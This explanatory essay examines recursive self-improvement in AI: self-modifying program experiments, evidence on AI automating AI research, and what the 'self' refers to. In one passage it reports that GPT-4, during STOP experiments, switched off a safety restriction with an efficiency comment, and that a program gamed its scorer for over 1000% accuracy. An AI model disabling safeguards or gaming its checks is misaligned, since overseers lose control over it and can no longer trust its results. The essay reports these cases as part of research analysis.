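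The policy did improve in one way. By the third round the agents had raised their internal test score from 0.84 to 0.93, but the leaderboard score had only risen from 0.84 to 0.85. So the overseeing agent told the next round's agents to look for changes that might lower the internal score but still help on the leaderboard. In the fourth round the internal score fell to 0.89 and the leaderboard score rose to 0.86.

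Shi and colleagues see this as evidence that such a loop can revise the rules of its own search. It can, but people had written fixed instructions for the overseeing agent, which it could not edit. Under these instructions, the leaderboard already ranked above the internal score, and the agent had to watch the gap between them. The improvement per round also fell from 0.02 in the first two rounds to 0.01 in the last two, so the results show no sign of acceleration. Without a comparison run in which the policy stayed the same, it is impossible to know how much the revision contributed. The leaderboard also guided the search, so it is a less independent test of the final model, and the result comes from one campaign that nobody has repeated.

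### Why a model cannot edit itself like a program

No model in these experiments read its own weights and rewrote them. A programmer can find the function that sorts a list and replace it with a faster one, but a model's weights have no labels showing what they do, and a single skill may depend on a great many of them. The model uses its weights to process text, but it does not receive them as text, and there would be far too many to fit. The 4-billion-parameter model in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* could take in about 262,000 tokens, or pieces of text, at a time. Even if each weight took up only one token, only about one 15,000th of them would fit at once.

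In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) propose a threshold for self-improvement, by analogy with von Neumann's critical level of complexity. A system crosses the threshold when it is capable of introspection, meaning that it can simulate its own operation well enough to find and correct its faults. Introspection in this sense does not imply consciousness.

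The logician Stephen Kleene proved that for any computable way of transforming programs, some program behaves exactly like its own transformed version. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang use this result to construct a program that simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and produces a modified version of its code. They prove that repeated modifications of such a program can reach any other program. Conversely, they prove that a finite, self-contained program can deliberately change every part of itself only if it contains a working body, a description of that body and an interpreter that can turn the description back into a working program. A Gödel machine has this structure, but a model with no access to its weights does not.

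These theorems are about which changes a program can make to itself, and a program that can turn itself into any other program can also turn itself into a worse one. The paper also proves that no general method can decide whether a change is an improvement. It conjectures that AI systems below the threshold will stall or deteriorate, while those above it can keep improving, but it doesn't claim to have proved this for language models.

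Zhang, Yuan and Zhang base their view that current models are below the threshold on experiments with mixed results. In one, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour, which suggests the first had some private access to its own workings. Another study tested 21 models and found no such advantage. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conclude that today's models have only "quasi-introspection", a patchy and unreliable knowledge of themselves.

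This argument depends heavily on the assumption that the program is self-contained. In real training, the algorithm that adjusts the weights is outside the model and doesn't require an explanation of what each weight does. In the earlier example, M1 could start the training run for M2 even if it could explain its own weights no better than the company's engineers can. If the threshold exists, it would make it hard for a model to redesign itself from the inside, but it would do little to stop a model from building a successor.

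### What takes the place of human judgement

A model that supplies the material for its own further training falls between these two cases. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes a method of this kind called Self-Rewarding Language Models. The same model writes answers and grades them, and training on the grades makes it better at both. If the retrained model counts as the same system, this method is closer to the single-system reading than STOP or the Darwin Gödel Machine, because training changes the model's weights and, with them, its ability to judge improvements.

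A model that tries to improve itself may be wrong about which of its answers are good. When one model both answers and grades, it tends to make the same mistakes in both roles, and Chen and colleagues cite work showing that such loops over-reward the errors the model is most confident about. They argue that every self-improvement loop rests on the claim that some signal can stand in for human judgement, and they rank these signals by reliability. Formal proofs are the most reliable, followed by running code against tests, and then by learned judges, such as another model that gives marks. A model's confidence in its own answers is the least reliable.

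By this ranking, the Gödel machine has the best possible signal but can rarely use it. STOP, the Darwin Gödel Machine and A-Evolve-Training rank one step lower because their tests are easy to run but incomplete. In the STOP experiments, for example, a program returned its predictions in a format that the scoring code didn't expect, and was scored at over 1000% accuracy. GPT-4 also turned off a safety restriction in 0.42% of 10,000 attempts to improve the improver program, usually with a comment about efficiency. It could do this because the restriction was a setting in the code it was rewriting.

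Chen and colleagues find that systems with more reliable signals have improved themselves more, although they describe this as a pattern across the papers, not a measured law. They report a small experiment that illustrates this. Models from three companies criticised and revised their own work ten times with no outside check, and the amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%. A single verification step in the third round was enough for them to make progress again.

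*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports that more than two thirds of the self-improvement systems it surveyed check their results against a fixed target that a machine can verify. Such targets are common in programming and mathematics, which helps to explain why researchers have built self-improvement loops there. They are less common for deciding which research problem deserves a year's work, and people still make most of those decisions.

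The survey reserves the term "open-ended recursive self-improvement" for systems that change their own standards of improvement as well as themselves, with no fixed outside reference. Nearly all the work it covers falls short of this, and so do the three experiments above, because people chose what each system had to improve at. A-Evolve-Training came closest when it stopped relying on its internal score, but it relied instead on a leaderboard it could not change. If the puzzles on that leaderboard had been a poor guide to useful reasoning, the loop could not have detected this.

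## How would AI systems design better AI systems?

AI systems would design better AI systems mostly by doing the jobs of the people who design them now. These people choose a research question, write the code, try the idea on small models and decide what the results mean. They then prepare data and practice tasks, carry out the large training run and test the new model. The company gives that model to its researchers, who use it to start again. AI systems doing these jobs would not need to read or rewrite a model's weights, because a training algorithm sets them.

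Most figures on how much of this work AI already does come from AI companies. The most detailed are in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. Anthropic develops the Claude models and uses them heavily in its own research. The figures are self-reported, and Anthropic, like any company, has an interest in how capable its products look, although it states many of the figures' weaknesses.

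### Choosing a research question

People still make most of these choices. Anthropic says that Claude can match or beat skilled researchers at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still falls well short when it has to choose the goal. One employee said that humans have the ideas and the models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before.

Anthropic has tested how well Claude models make a smaller choice, the next step within an investigation. It picked 129 moments from real research sessions between January and March 2026 at which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better suggestion. It chose Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November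 2025, 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, from April 2026, 64% of the time.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had done badly, so this doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than they do. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because both models were tested on the same moments, but it still depends on one Claude model's assessment of another.

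In September 2026, Anthropic reported in an index covering all its research that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. A few months of ratings by the company's own models are weak evidence for that projection. Leading a project is also different from deciding whether it is worth doing.

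A shortage of ideas does not seem to be holding this step back. Anthropic reports that its employees, working with highly capable models, now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue, so someone has to decide which ones deserve people's time and compute.

### Writing the code

AI has taken over more of this step than of any other. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it is based on lines of code, regardless of their quality.

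The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much it speeds up engineers. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that nobody knows how to convert one into the other. A model could write nearly all of an engineer's code but save her little time if she had to describe every change in detail and then check it.

Some of Anthropic's other evidence is more relevant. Claude succeeded in 76% of coding sessions on the most open-ended problems in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier, though a Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, but nobody would have spent that long on them, so the company saved less than four years of work.

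Outside measurements of programmers have found much smaller effects. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, timed open-source developers on tasks with and without AI. In early 2025, AI made tasks take 19% longer. In a later study, developers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

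Both later results are consistent with AI having made no difference. METR still thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by late 2025, because the study may have missed the developers and tasks that AI helped most. The results come from older models and people outside the AI companies, so they are weak evidence about Anthropic in 2026. They are better evidence about how far to trust developers' own estimates, which METR had earlier found quite unreliable.

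At Anthropic, people still direct the work and review much of the code, and review has become a bottleneck. A Claude model now reads every proposed change as well. When Anthropic tried this reviewer on old code, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. The company explains the bottleneck with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about processes in which only one part gets faster. If that part takes up a share p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the whole process becomes

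1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Suppose that writing code takes up 40% of a project and becomes eight times as fast. The project then runs about 1.5 times as fast, and even if the code took no time at all, it would run only about 1.7 times as fast.

Another drawback of AI-written code, according to *My picture of the present in AI*, is that it is now more common for nobody, including the AI, to understand well how some code works or fits into a larger system. This may matter less in research than elsewhere, because experiments are usually small and fairly self-contained, and a mistake in one is rarely a catastrophe.

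### Running small experiments

AI is strongest at experiments in which someone else has set the goal and a program can measure progress towards it. Anthropic repeats the same test with each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

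These numbers are useful for comparing models because every model starts from the same code. They do not mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times as fast. As Anthropic acknowledges, the possible speedup depends on how inefficient the code was to begin with. The code for its real training runs is presumably much more efficient already.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) addresses the same kind of problem. A language model proposes changes to programs, an automatic evaluator scores each candidate, and an evolutionary search builds on the results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) includes AlphaEvolve in a table of such experiments and notes that its developers report improvements on mathematical and computing tasks. The paper classes both AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine as research that a program can verify.

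Anthropic has also let agents design the experiments themselves. In a project from April 2026, the question was roughly whether a weaker model could reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. The weak model's own performance set a floor, and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers set a ceiling. Anthropic scored each method by how much of the gap it closed:

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

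For example, if the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, a method that scored 70 would close half the gap. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the actual gap in roughly a week. The Claude agents closed 97%, using a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of compute. They proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with each other.

This result is impressive, but the agents worked several times as many hours as two people work in a week, and it did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, which gave the agents a score to aim at. Many research questions have no such score.

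This step is increasingly limited by compute. Anthropic says that running an experiment now takes almost no human time, and that progress depends mostly on how fast a company can run experiments and how many it can run at once. Better models can help by choosing experiments well or reducing the compute each one uses, but every experiment still needs chips.

### Judging the results

To find out how agents manage without a score to aim at, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave them the research questions behind two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the "personas" that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect a change in the kind of data given to a model that makes predictions from tables.

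Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, further credits for chips, and full access to the web. It could delegate tasks to other agents and send drafts to AI reviewers. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's work as if for a conference, on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents' work received a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections.

The engineering went well. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, used hundreds of hours of chip time and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable rewrite. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this before the experiment, 9 expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

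The agents misinterpreted their results. They started with sensible hypotheses, close to the human authors' own, but abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent tried a few ways of using signals from inside the table-reading model, and when these failed, it concluded that no such signal would work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". The other agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but once the first gave some basic positive results, it ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours.

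Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent, and they had plenty of criticism to work from. Over fifteen rounds of revision, their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed a different approach.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI reviewers can recognise good research more reliably than agents can produce it, developers could use the reviews as a training signal. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewers recognise quality or reject everything.

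Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold, produced nearly all the same failures, so neither Claude nor its scaffold is likely to be the whole explanation. AI companies have since released stronger models, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

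OpenAI describes a similar role for people. In September 2026, it said in a post called "Research acceleration" that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that month that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. OpenAI's next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

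How much these failures of judgement slow the loop depends on how much of AI development needs open-ended research. Anthropic argues that little of it does, because ideas as important as the transformer, the architecture behind today's leading language models, come years apart. In between, it says, people make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude does this kind of work well. Anthropic also argues that even if Claude never learned to choose good problems, each researcher could direct far more work than before. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended, and their experiment was not designed to find out.

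### Preparing the data and training the model

An idea that works on small models still has to become part of a large training run. The company needs text for the first stage and practice environments for later stages, where a model attempts tasks and a program or another model scores the attempts. A model can write these tasks and the code that checks the answers. People have to make sure the checks reward the right thing, because a successor trained on a faulty check will learn to exploit it. Writing more tasks is quick, but finding out whether models learn anything useful from them takes more training runs.

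In July 2026, according to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a model called Luna and had saved researchers several weeks. This is a clear case of one model helping to build another, but it is weak evidence. The 81-page system card, in which OpenAI describes its tests, does not mention Sol's contribution. Luna is also smaller and presumably cheaper than Sol, so it was not the next, more capable researcher that the loop requires.

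During the large run, AI can watch for faults and help repair them. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the computers. In about two hours, Claude found the obscure debugging setting that was responsible and confirmed a fix, work that would normally have taken two or three days.

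Saving days of repair work doesn't shorten the training run itself. A company can shorten it by using more chips or a more efficient method, and AI can help find that method. People still commit the money and make the most important contributions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying METR had concluded that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own".

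### Testing the successor and putting it to work

AI also does some of the testing, as when Claude models judge other Claude models' coding sessions. People choose the tests and decide whether the results justify using or releasing the model. Models are increasingly too capable for existing tests to measure. Scores on one standard software engineering test rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years. METR measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, close to the most that METR could measure without new tasks. Longer tasks take more time to write and run, so testing could slow down as models improve.

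Once a company trusts a new model enough to use it, the model can start work almost immediately, in as many copies as the company has chips to run. Researchers can start using it before its public release, as Anthropic's did with Mythos Preview, and they begin their next project with a better assistant.

It is hard to measure how much AI helps researchers by asking them. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. By October, The Indian Express reports, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

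METR considered the October answers very weak evidence. They came from informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat service, and respondents put little effort into their answers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Even an accurate answer would describe only one person's work. If a researcher finishes her tasks 12 times as fast and then waits for chips or a colleague's decision, the company speeds up by much less.

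### How much faster the whole loop runs

On 5 November 2026 METR published its own estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. It had worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October, and Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training and compute, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* explains that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies have given it tokens and access to models.

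METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this judgement on all the evidence it had seen, and would not have been surprised by a true figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The report, as quoted by thezvi, also gives a narrower statistical result. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

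METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had earlier published in its Haiku 5.5 system card, because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. thezvi argues that someone who looked only at public models could still have believed that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend.

Faster progress doesn't by itself show that AI caused the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. On the simplest reading, if progress went from 1 unit a year to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra unit, and progress without it would have been 1.2 units a year. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

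New training methods can also speed up progress. In April 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined. The cause seemed to be reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models first appeared in 2024, within METR's baseline period, so their arrival cannot by itself explain a further rise after October 2025. But another change in method could have a similar effect, which outsiders would find hard to distinguish from the effect of AI assistance.

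uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German METR's reasons why its estimate might be too high or too low. The estimate could be too high because the index favours tasks whose results are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It could be too low because some growth rates had recently risen again, and because the index had sometimes understated gains in real-world usefulness. The index's preference for easily checked tasks matters most here, because models that get better at tasks with a clear score may not get better as quickly at the judgements that Kirgis and colleagues' agents got wrong.

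Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that they depended on evidence it could not show. METR admitted that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might help other companies go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report from Anthropic.

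The findings added to what the company had already said in public. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and said that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL. Months earlier, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had raised a related objection to the company's February risk report, saying that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it automated all of it.

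Anthropic's staff told METR that the acceleration came mainly from AI assistance rather than from fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. If METR is right, models that can't run a research programme alone have already helped to make progress considerably faster. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the following 12 months, but it was not confident, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the evaluation.

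According to The Indian Express, METR's data included three unreleased models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 between August and September, and Model 4 between September and October. These dates show how quickly a new model can follow an old one when people and AI work on it together, but not how much each model contributed to the next, since the training runs may have overlapped. In the current loop, people use existing models for part of the work of building different, later models.

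## Why is the "self" usually taken to be AI systems in general?

Most writers now take the "self" to be AI systems in general because of how companies build AI. One model helps build another, and many other systems and people contribute, so no single system improves itself. A LessWrong post, *recursive self improvement is three different things*, says the dominant notion in formal models of rapid AI progress and in big-picture forecasting is AI that shortens the AI research cycle. It distinguishes improving the process that produces intelligence from an intelligence modifying itself.

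Five main arguments support the collective reading. Some of them show only that the "self" can't be one fixed program, which leaves open whether it is one company's line of models or the whole field.

### The builder and the result are different systems

The argument from succession is that one system helps with the research and the training run produces a different one. If this process is self-improvement, the "self" has to include both systems.

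Forecasters often describe recursive self-improvement as a process involving AI systems in general. Cunningham quotes a 2025 paper in which Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson discuss the hypothesis that AI able to automate AI research would quickly develop more advanced AI, which would then develop even more advanced AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also interprets Good as describing feedback in the development of technology.

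M1 and M2 are clearly different systems, but other cases are less clear. If a company trains M1 for another week, most of its weights may change slightly, and whether the result counts as a new model or the old one with more training is a matter of convention.

The larger problem is that the argument assumes the process is self-improvement. Someone who holds the single-system reading can agree that M1 and M2 are different systems and conclude that the process isn't self-improvement. The argument shows that the single-system reading doesn't describe what AI companies are doing, but not that the companies are right to call it self-improvement. It also doesn't show that the "self" is AI systems in general, because a "self" that includes M1, M2 and M3 need not include anyone else's models.

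### What is left after many rewrites

Even a program that rewrites itself may not have a lasting "self", a problem Yampolskiy raised in 2015. He held that recursive self-improvement, unlike ordinary self-improvement, could replace a system's original algorithm with a completely different approach, and could do so several times. Most of the source code might then change from one generation to the next, so he asked of the "self": "If it is not the source code comprising the agent then what is it?"

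His reasoning has two premises. The process replaces most of the system's code in each generation, and the system is nothing more than its code. It follows that after a few generations there is nothing left of the original to be the "self". If each generation keeps 40% of the code it inherits, only about 1% of the original is left after five generations:

0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01.

Yampolskiy suggested changing the name to "Recursive Source-code Improvement", which keeps the initials and avoids the philosophical problem. On this description, the system is trying to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals, rather than trying to improve itself.

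This argument applies even to the Gödel machine, the case that best fits the single-system reading. After a Gödel machine has rewritten all its software, the computer may be running a program that shares no code with the one its designers installed. The old program produced a new one and then stopped running, which is roughly what happened to M1. The Gödel machine made the change inside one computer, perhaps in an instant, while the company needed a training run, but both ended up with a different program.

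The premise that a system is nothing more than its code is weak. A city can replace every building over a few centuries and still be the same city, because each stage grew out of the one before. A program that rewrites itself could also remain the same program, especially if its goals and memories carried over. But if this kind of continuity is enough, a line of models may also count as one system. M2 does the same job as M1 in the same scaffold and may have learned partly from M1's work, though training does not guarantee that it has M1's goals. The single-system reading needs a standard of identity by which a program remains the same system after a total rewrite but M1 and M2 are different systems, and such a standard is hard to find.

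Yampolskiy's new name has its own problem, because a model's abilities lie mainly in its weights. If M1 prepared better training data and the company trained M2 on it with the same code as before, M2 would be better than M1 even though the source code hadn't changed.

Yampolskiy also had reservations about the collective reading. He called recursive self-improvement "direct" when the system itself makes all the modifications, and "indirect" when a mixed team makes them, as when scientists use better software tools to write better AI. Because the scientists themselves remain the same, he thought this limited, present-day version did not really count as self-improvement.

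### Work that no single system does

Different instances, models and tools supply the ideas, code, experiments, data and tests needed to build M2. The argument is that if no single system does the improving, the "self" has to be the whole collection.

In 2021, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement" (PASTA), meaning AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. In a passage that Cunningham quotes, he specified that PASTA could be "either a single system or a collection of systems". He defined it by the work it does, so the number of systems doesn't matter to the definition.

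Later forecasts often assume a large number of AI systems. Davidson and Tom Houlden define full automation of AI research as replacing each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. A company with 1,000 researchers would then have 30,000 AI systems, which by simple multiplication would do as much thinking as 900,000 people.

Genewein and colleagues discuss how such a group could become more capable than its members. AI systems could divide a problem among specialists and so get around the limits of any one model, such as how much text it can take in at once. They might form an automated company with aims distinct from those of the systems within it. Genewein and colleagues, citing Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), say this arrangement could emerge from a market in AI services and tools without anyone designing it.

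The number of workers doesn't settle how many "selves" there are. A human brain has many specialised parts, but people usually think of its owner as one self. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky similarly described human abilities as the products of production lines inside the mind. The 10,000 instances of M1 have identical weights and can read each other's notes. If one instance assigned all the work, it might be more natural to call them one system with 10,000 parts. Genewein and colleagues think AI groups could be run centrally far more easily than human ones, since an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee.

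So the division of labour rules out a single instance as the "self", but not a single model. It is a better argument for the collective reading when the work involves models from several companies, or when only the group improves. Suppose ten agents each spend a fifth of their time repairing broken software. If one of them takes over all the repairs and does them more efficiently, the others can use the time they save to find further ways of dividing the work, so the group gets better at improving itself even if no model changes.

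Genewein and colleagues call this cooperative self-improvement and compare it with the way farming freed some people to do science. They also say specialisation among today's agents is often superficial, because a group may consist of one general model given different instructions. The gains so far often come from doing many things at once.

### "Self" as a description of the loop

In a footnote, Genewein and colleagues call the "self" in recursive self-improvement structural, and add that "recursive auto-improvement" would do just as well. "Self" is used in much the same way in "self-fulfilling prophecy", where it means only that the prophecy helps to bring about what it predicts, so people don't usually ask which self is meant.

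The argument is that recursive self-improvement matters because each round of improvement feeds into the next. This can happen within one program or across thousands of systems. "Self" therefore describes how the process feeds back into itself and does not have to refer to a particular thing.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) presents a mathematical model based on this view. It treats recursive self-improvement as a property of a whole research and development system, which may include human researchers, laboratories, computing infrastructure and evaluation procedures. One quantity in the model, operational closure, is the fraction of a potential gain that survives the development process. For example, if M1's ideas could make the next round of research 20% more productive, but only half of that gain survives testing and reaches M2, the closure is 0.5 and the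 actual gain is 10%.

Closure is different from autonomy. A company can have high closure even with many human reviewers, if they check and use the AI's work efficiently, and a laboratory with no people in it can have low closure if most of what its agents produce fails the tests. Someone who looked only for an AI working alone could therefore misjudge how strong a loop is.

This reading also covers improvements that don't change a system's design. Genewein and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go by training on games against itself. Its design stayed fixed while its training data improved. Proofs, software tools and research papers can also improve AI systems without changing their design. For example, one company can train its model on a proof that another company's model found.

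Yudkowsky once defined recursion in nearly these terms. When Hanson asked him for a precise definition in a comment during the 2008 debate, he answered that a recursive process has a new feedback loop, which connects the final output of a chain of optimisation to the design of an optimiser near its start. His example was that "instead of evolution making minds, there are minds making minds". A series of AI systems that build their successors fits this definition at least as well as a program that edits itself. He was defining only the word "recursive", but his answer weakens the claim that his idea can't apply to successors.

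Hanson replied that ordinary economies contain such loops too. Better transport lets an economy specialise more, including in transport, which then improves again. A purely structural definition is too broad, and people have complained that the wide meaning covers every technology. A definition that requires AI to improve AI excludes Hanson's example.

Defining the "self" more broadly also makes it too easy to call a process self-improvement. If the "self" includes a company's human researchers, the company was improving itself long before it had any useful AI. Yampolskiy's remark about unenhanced scientists is useful here because it draws attention to whether the improver changes. When M2 replaces M1, a better AI takes over part of the research, while the human staff stay much the same. The more of the research AI does, the more reasonable it is to say that the improver has improved.

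This argument justifies the name better than the other four. It allows people to use "self-improvement" for a line of successors without claiming that M1 and M2 are the same thing. But it doesn't show whether the loop runs inside one company or through the whole field, which depends on whether improvements spread.

### Hanson's case that gains spread

Hanson began the debate in November 2008 with an imaginary company called UberTool. It owns tools that are useful for improving each other, and it plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can dominate most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

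The closest real example Hanson knew was the work of Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools, then led a team that tried to build them. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to about a thousand computer professionals. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. As far as Hanson could tell, the tools hadn't made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools.

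Hanson thought this was because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. These insights also spread, because competitors copy what they can observe, buy from each other and adopt the same standards. A project that keeps to itself therefore gives up more than it gains, so the community improves together and no project gets far ahead of the rest.

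Hanson also drew on history, noting that one form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but that farming and industry produced much less inequality between winners and losers. He thought this was mainly because information leaked more easily. He expected a future jump in growth to be worldwide unless the barriers to sharing information turned out to be more like those between humans and chimpanzees than those between farmers or manufacturers.

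Yudkowsky and Hanson were debating how AI would develop, not what "self" meant. Yudkowsky didn't believe the scenario he attributed to Hanson, but he still wrote that in it AI systems, their owners and the surrounding economy would undergo "a collective FOOM of self-improvement". (FOOM was the debate's word for an extremely rapid rise in capability.)

Burtsev's model shows why sharing could matter even more than Hanson suggested. Recall k, the number of further improvements that one improvement makes possible. Suppose that each improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.6 more at the same company and, if they share, 0.5 at the other. Without sharing, k is 0.6, so each company's loop fades after an average of 2.5 improvements. With sharing, each improvement leads to

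0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1

others, and the process grows. Burtsev proves a general version of this result for a simplified network of research groups without delays. A whole field can amplify its own progress even though no group in it could do so alone.

If the real figures were similar to these, only the two companies together could keep their improvement going. Nobody has measured the real figures, so this is only a possibility. But unlike the other arguments for the collective reading, it provides a case in which the field improves itself although none of its members does so alone.

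### Could one project pull ahead alone?

Yudkowsky replied that improvements would probably stay where they were made. He pointed out that nobody writing an AI program in 2008 could buy ready-made knowledge and plug it in. Two AIs that saw an apple for the first time might each form a concept of it and build on that concept, but their thoughts would in effect be in different languages. The barrier would be higher still between AIs with different designs. The same would apply to improvements in code, since a program can modify itself much more easily than it can sell the modification to a program built another way.

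He also doubted that an economy of specialised AIs would come first. He argued that doing biological research as well as a human requires abilities that would work in many other jobs, and compared expecting an AI to be humanlike at only one job to expecting an economy to make toasters but no dishwashers or light bulbs. He thought Hanson's example of Engelbart missed the main point, which was how quickly a competitor's output becomes part of the competitor itself. In his view, this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not.

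Hanson answered that new technologies start out in a "dizzying variety" of styles and then converge on shared standards, which let groups exchange improvements. He said loners who start from scratch rarely beat these groups. He also said visionary AI projects were incompatible with each other, as visionaries' projects always are.

Later developments support Hanson on this point. Today's leading language models use the same basic architecture, and they take in and produce text and code. One model can usually run a program that another wrote, and a new model can learn from an old one's output even if their weights have nothing in common. Yudkowsky was right that learned knowledge is hard to move directly between differently designed systems, but he underestimated how well they could share it through text.

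Competition between AI companies also provides some evidence that improvements spread. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* says that at least three companies take turns having the most capable model, while developers who publish their weights keep catching up. We would expect this if improvements leaked, but rivals could also keep up by making the same discoveries independently or by buying more compute.

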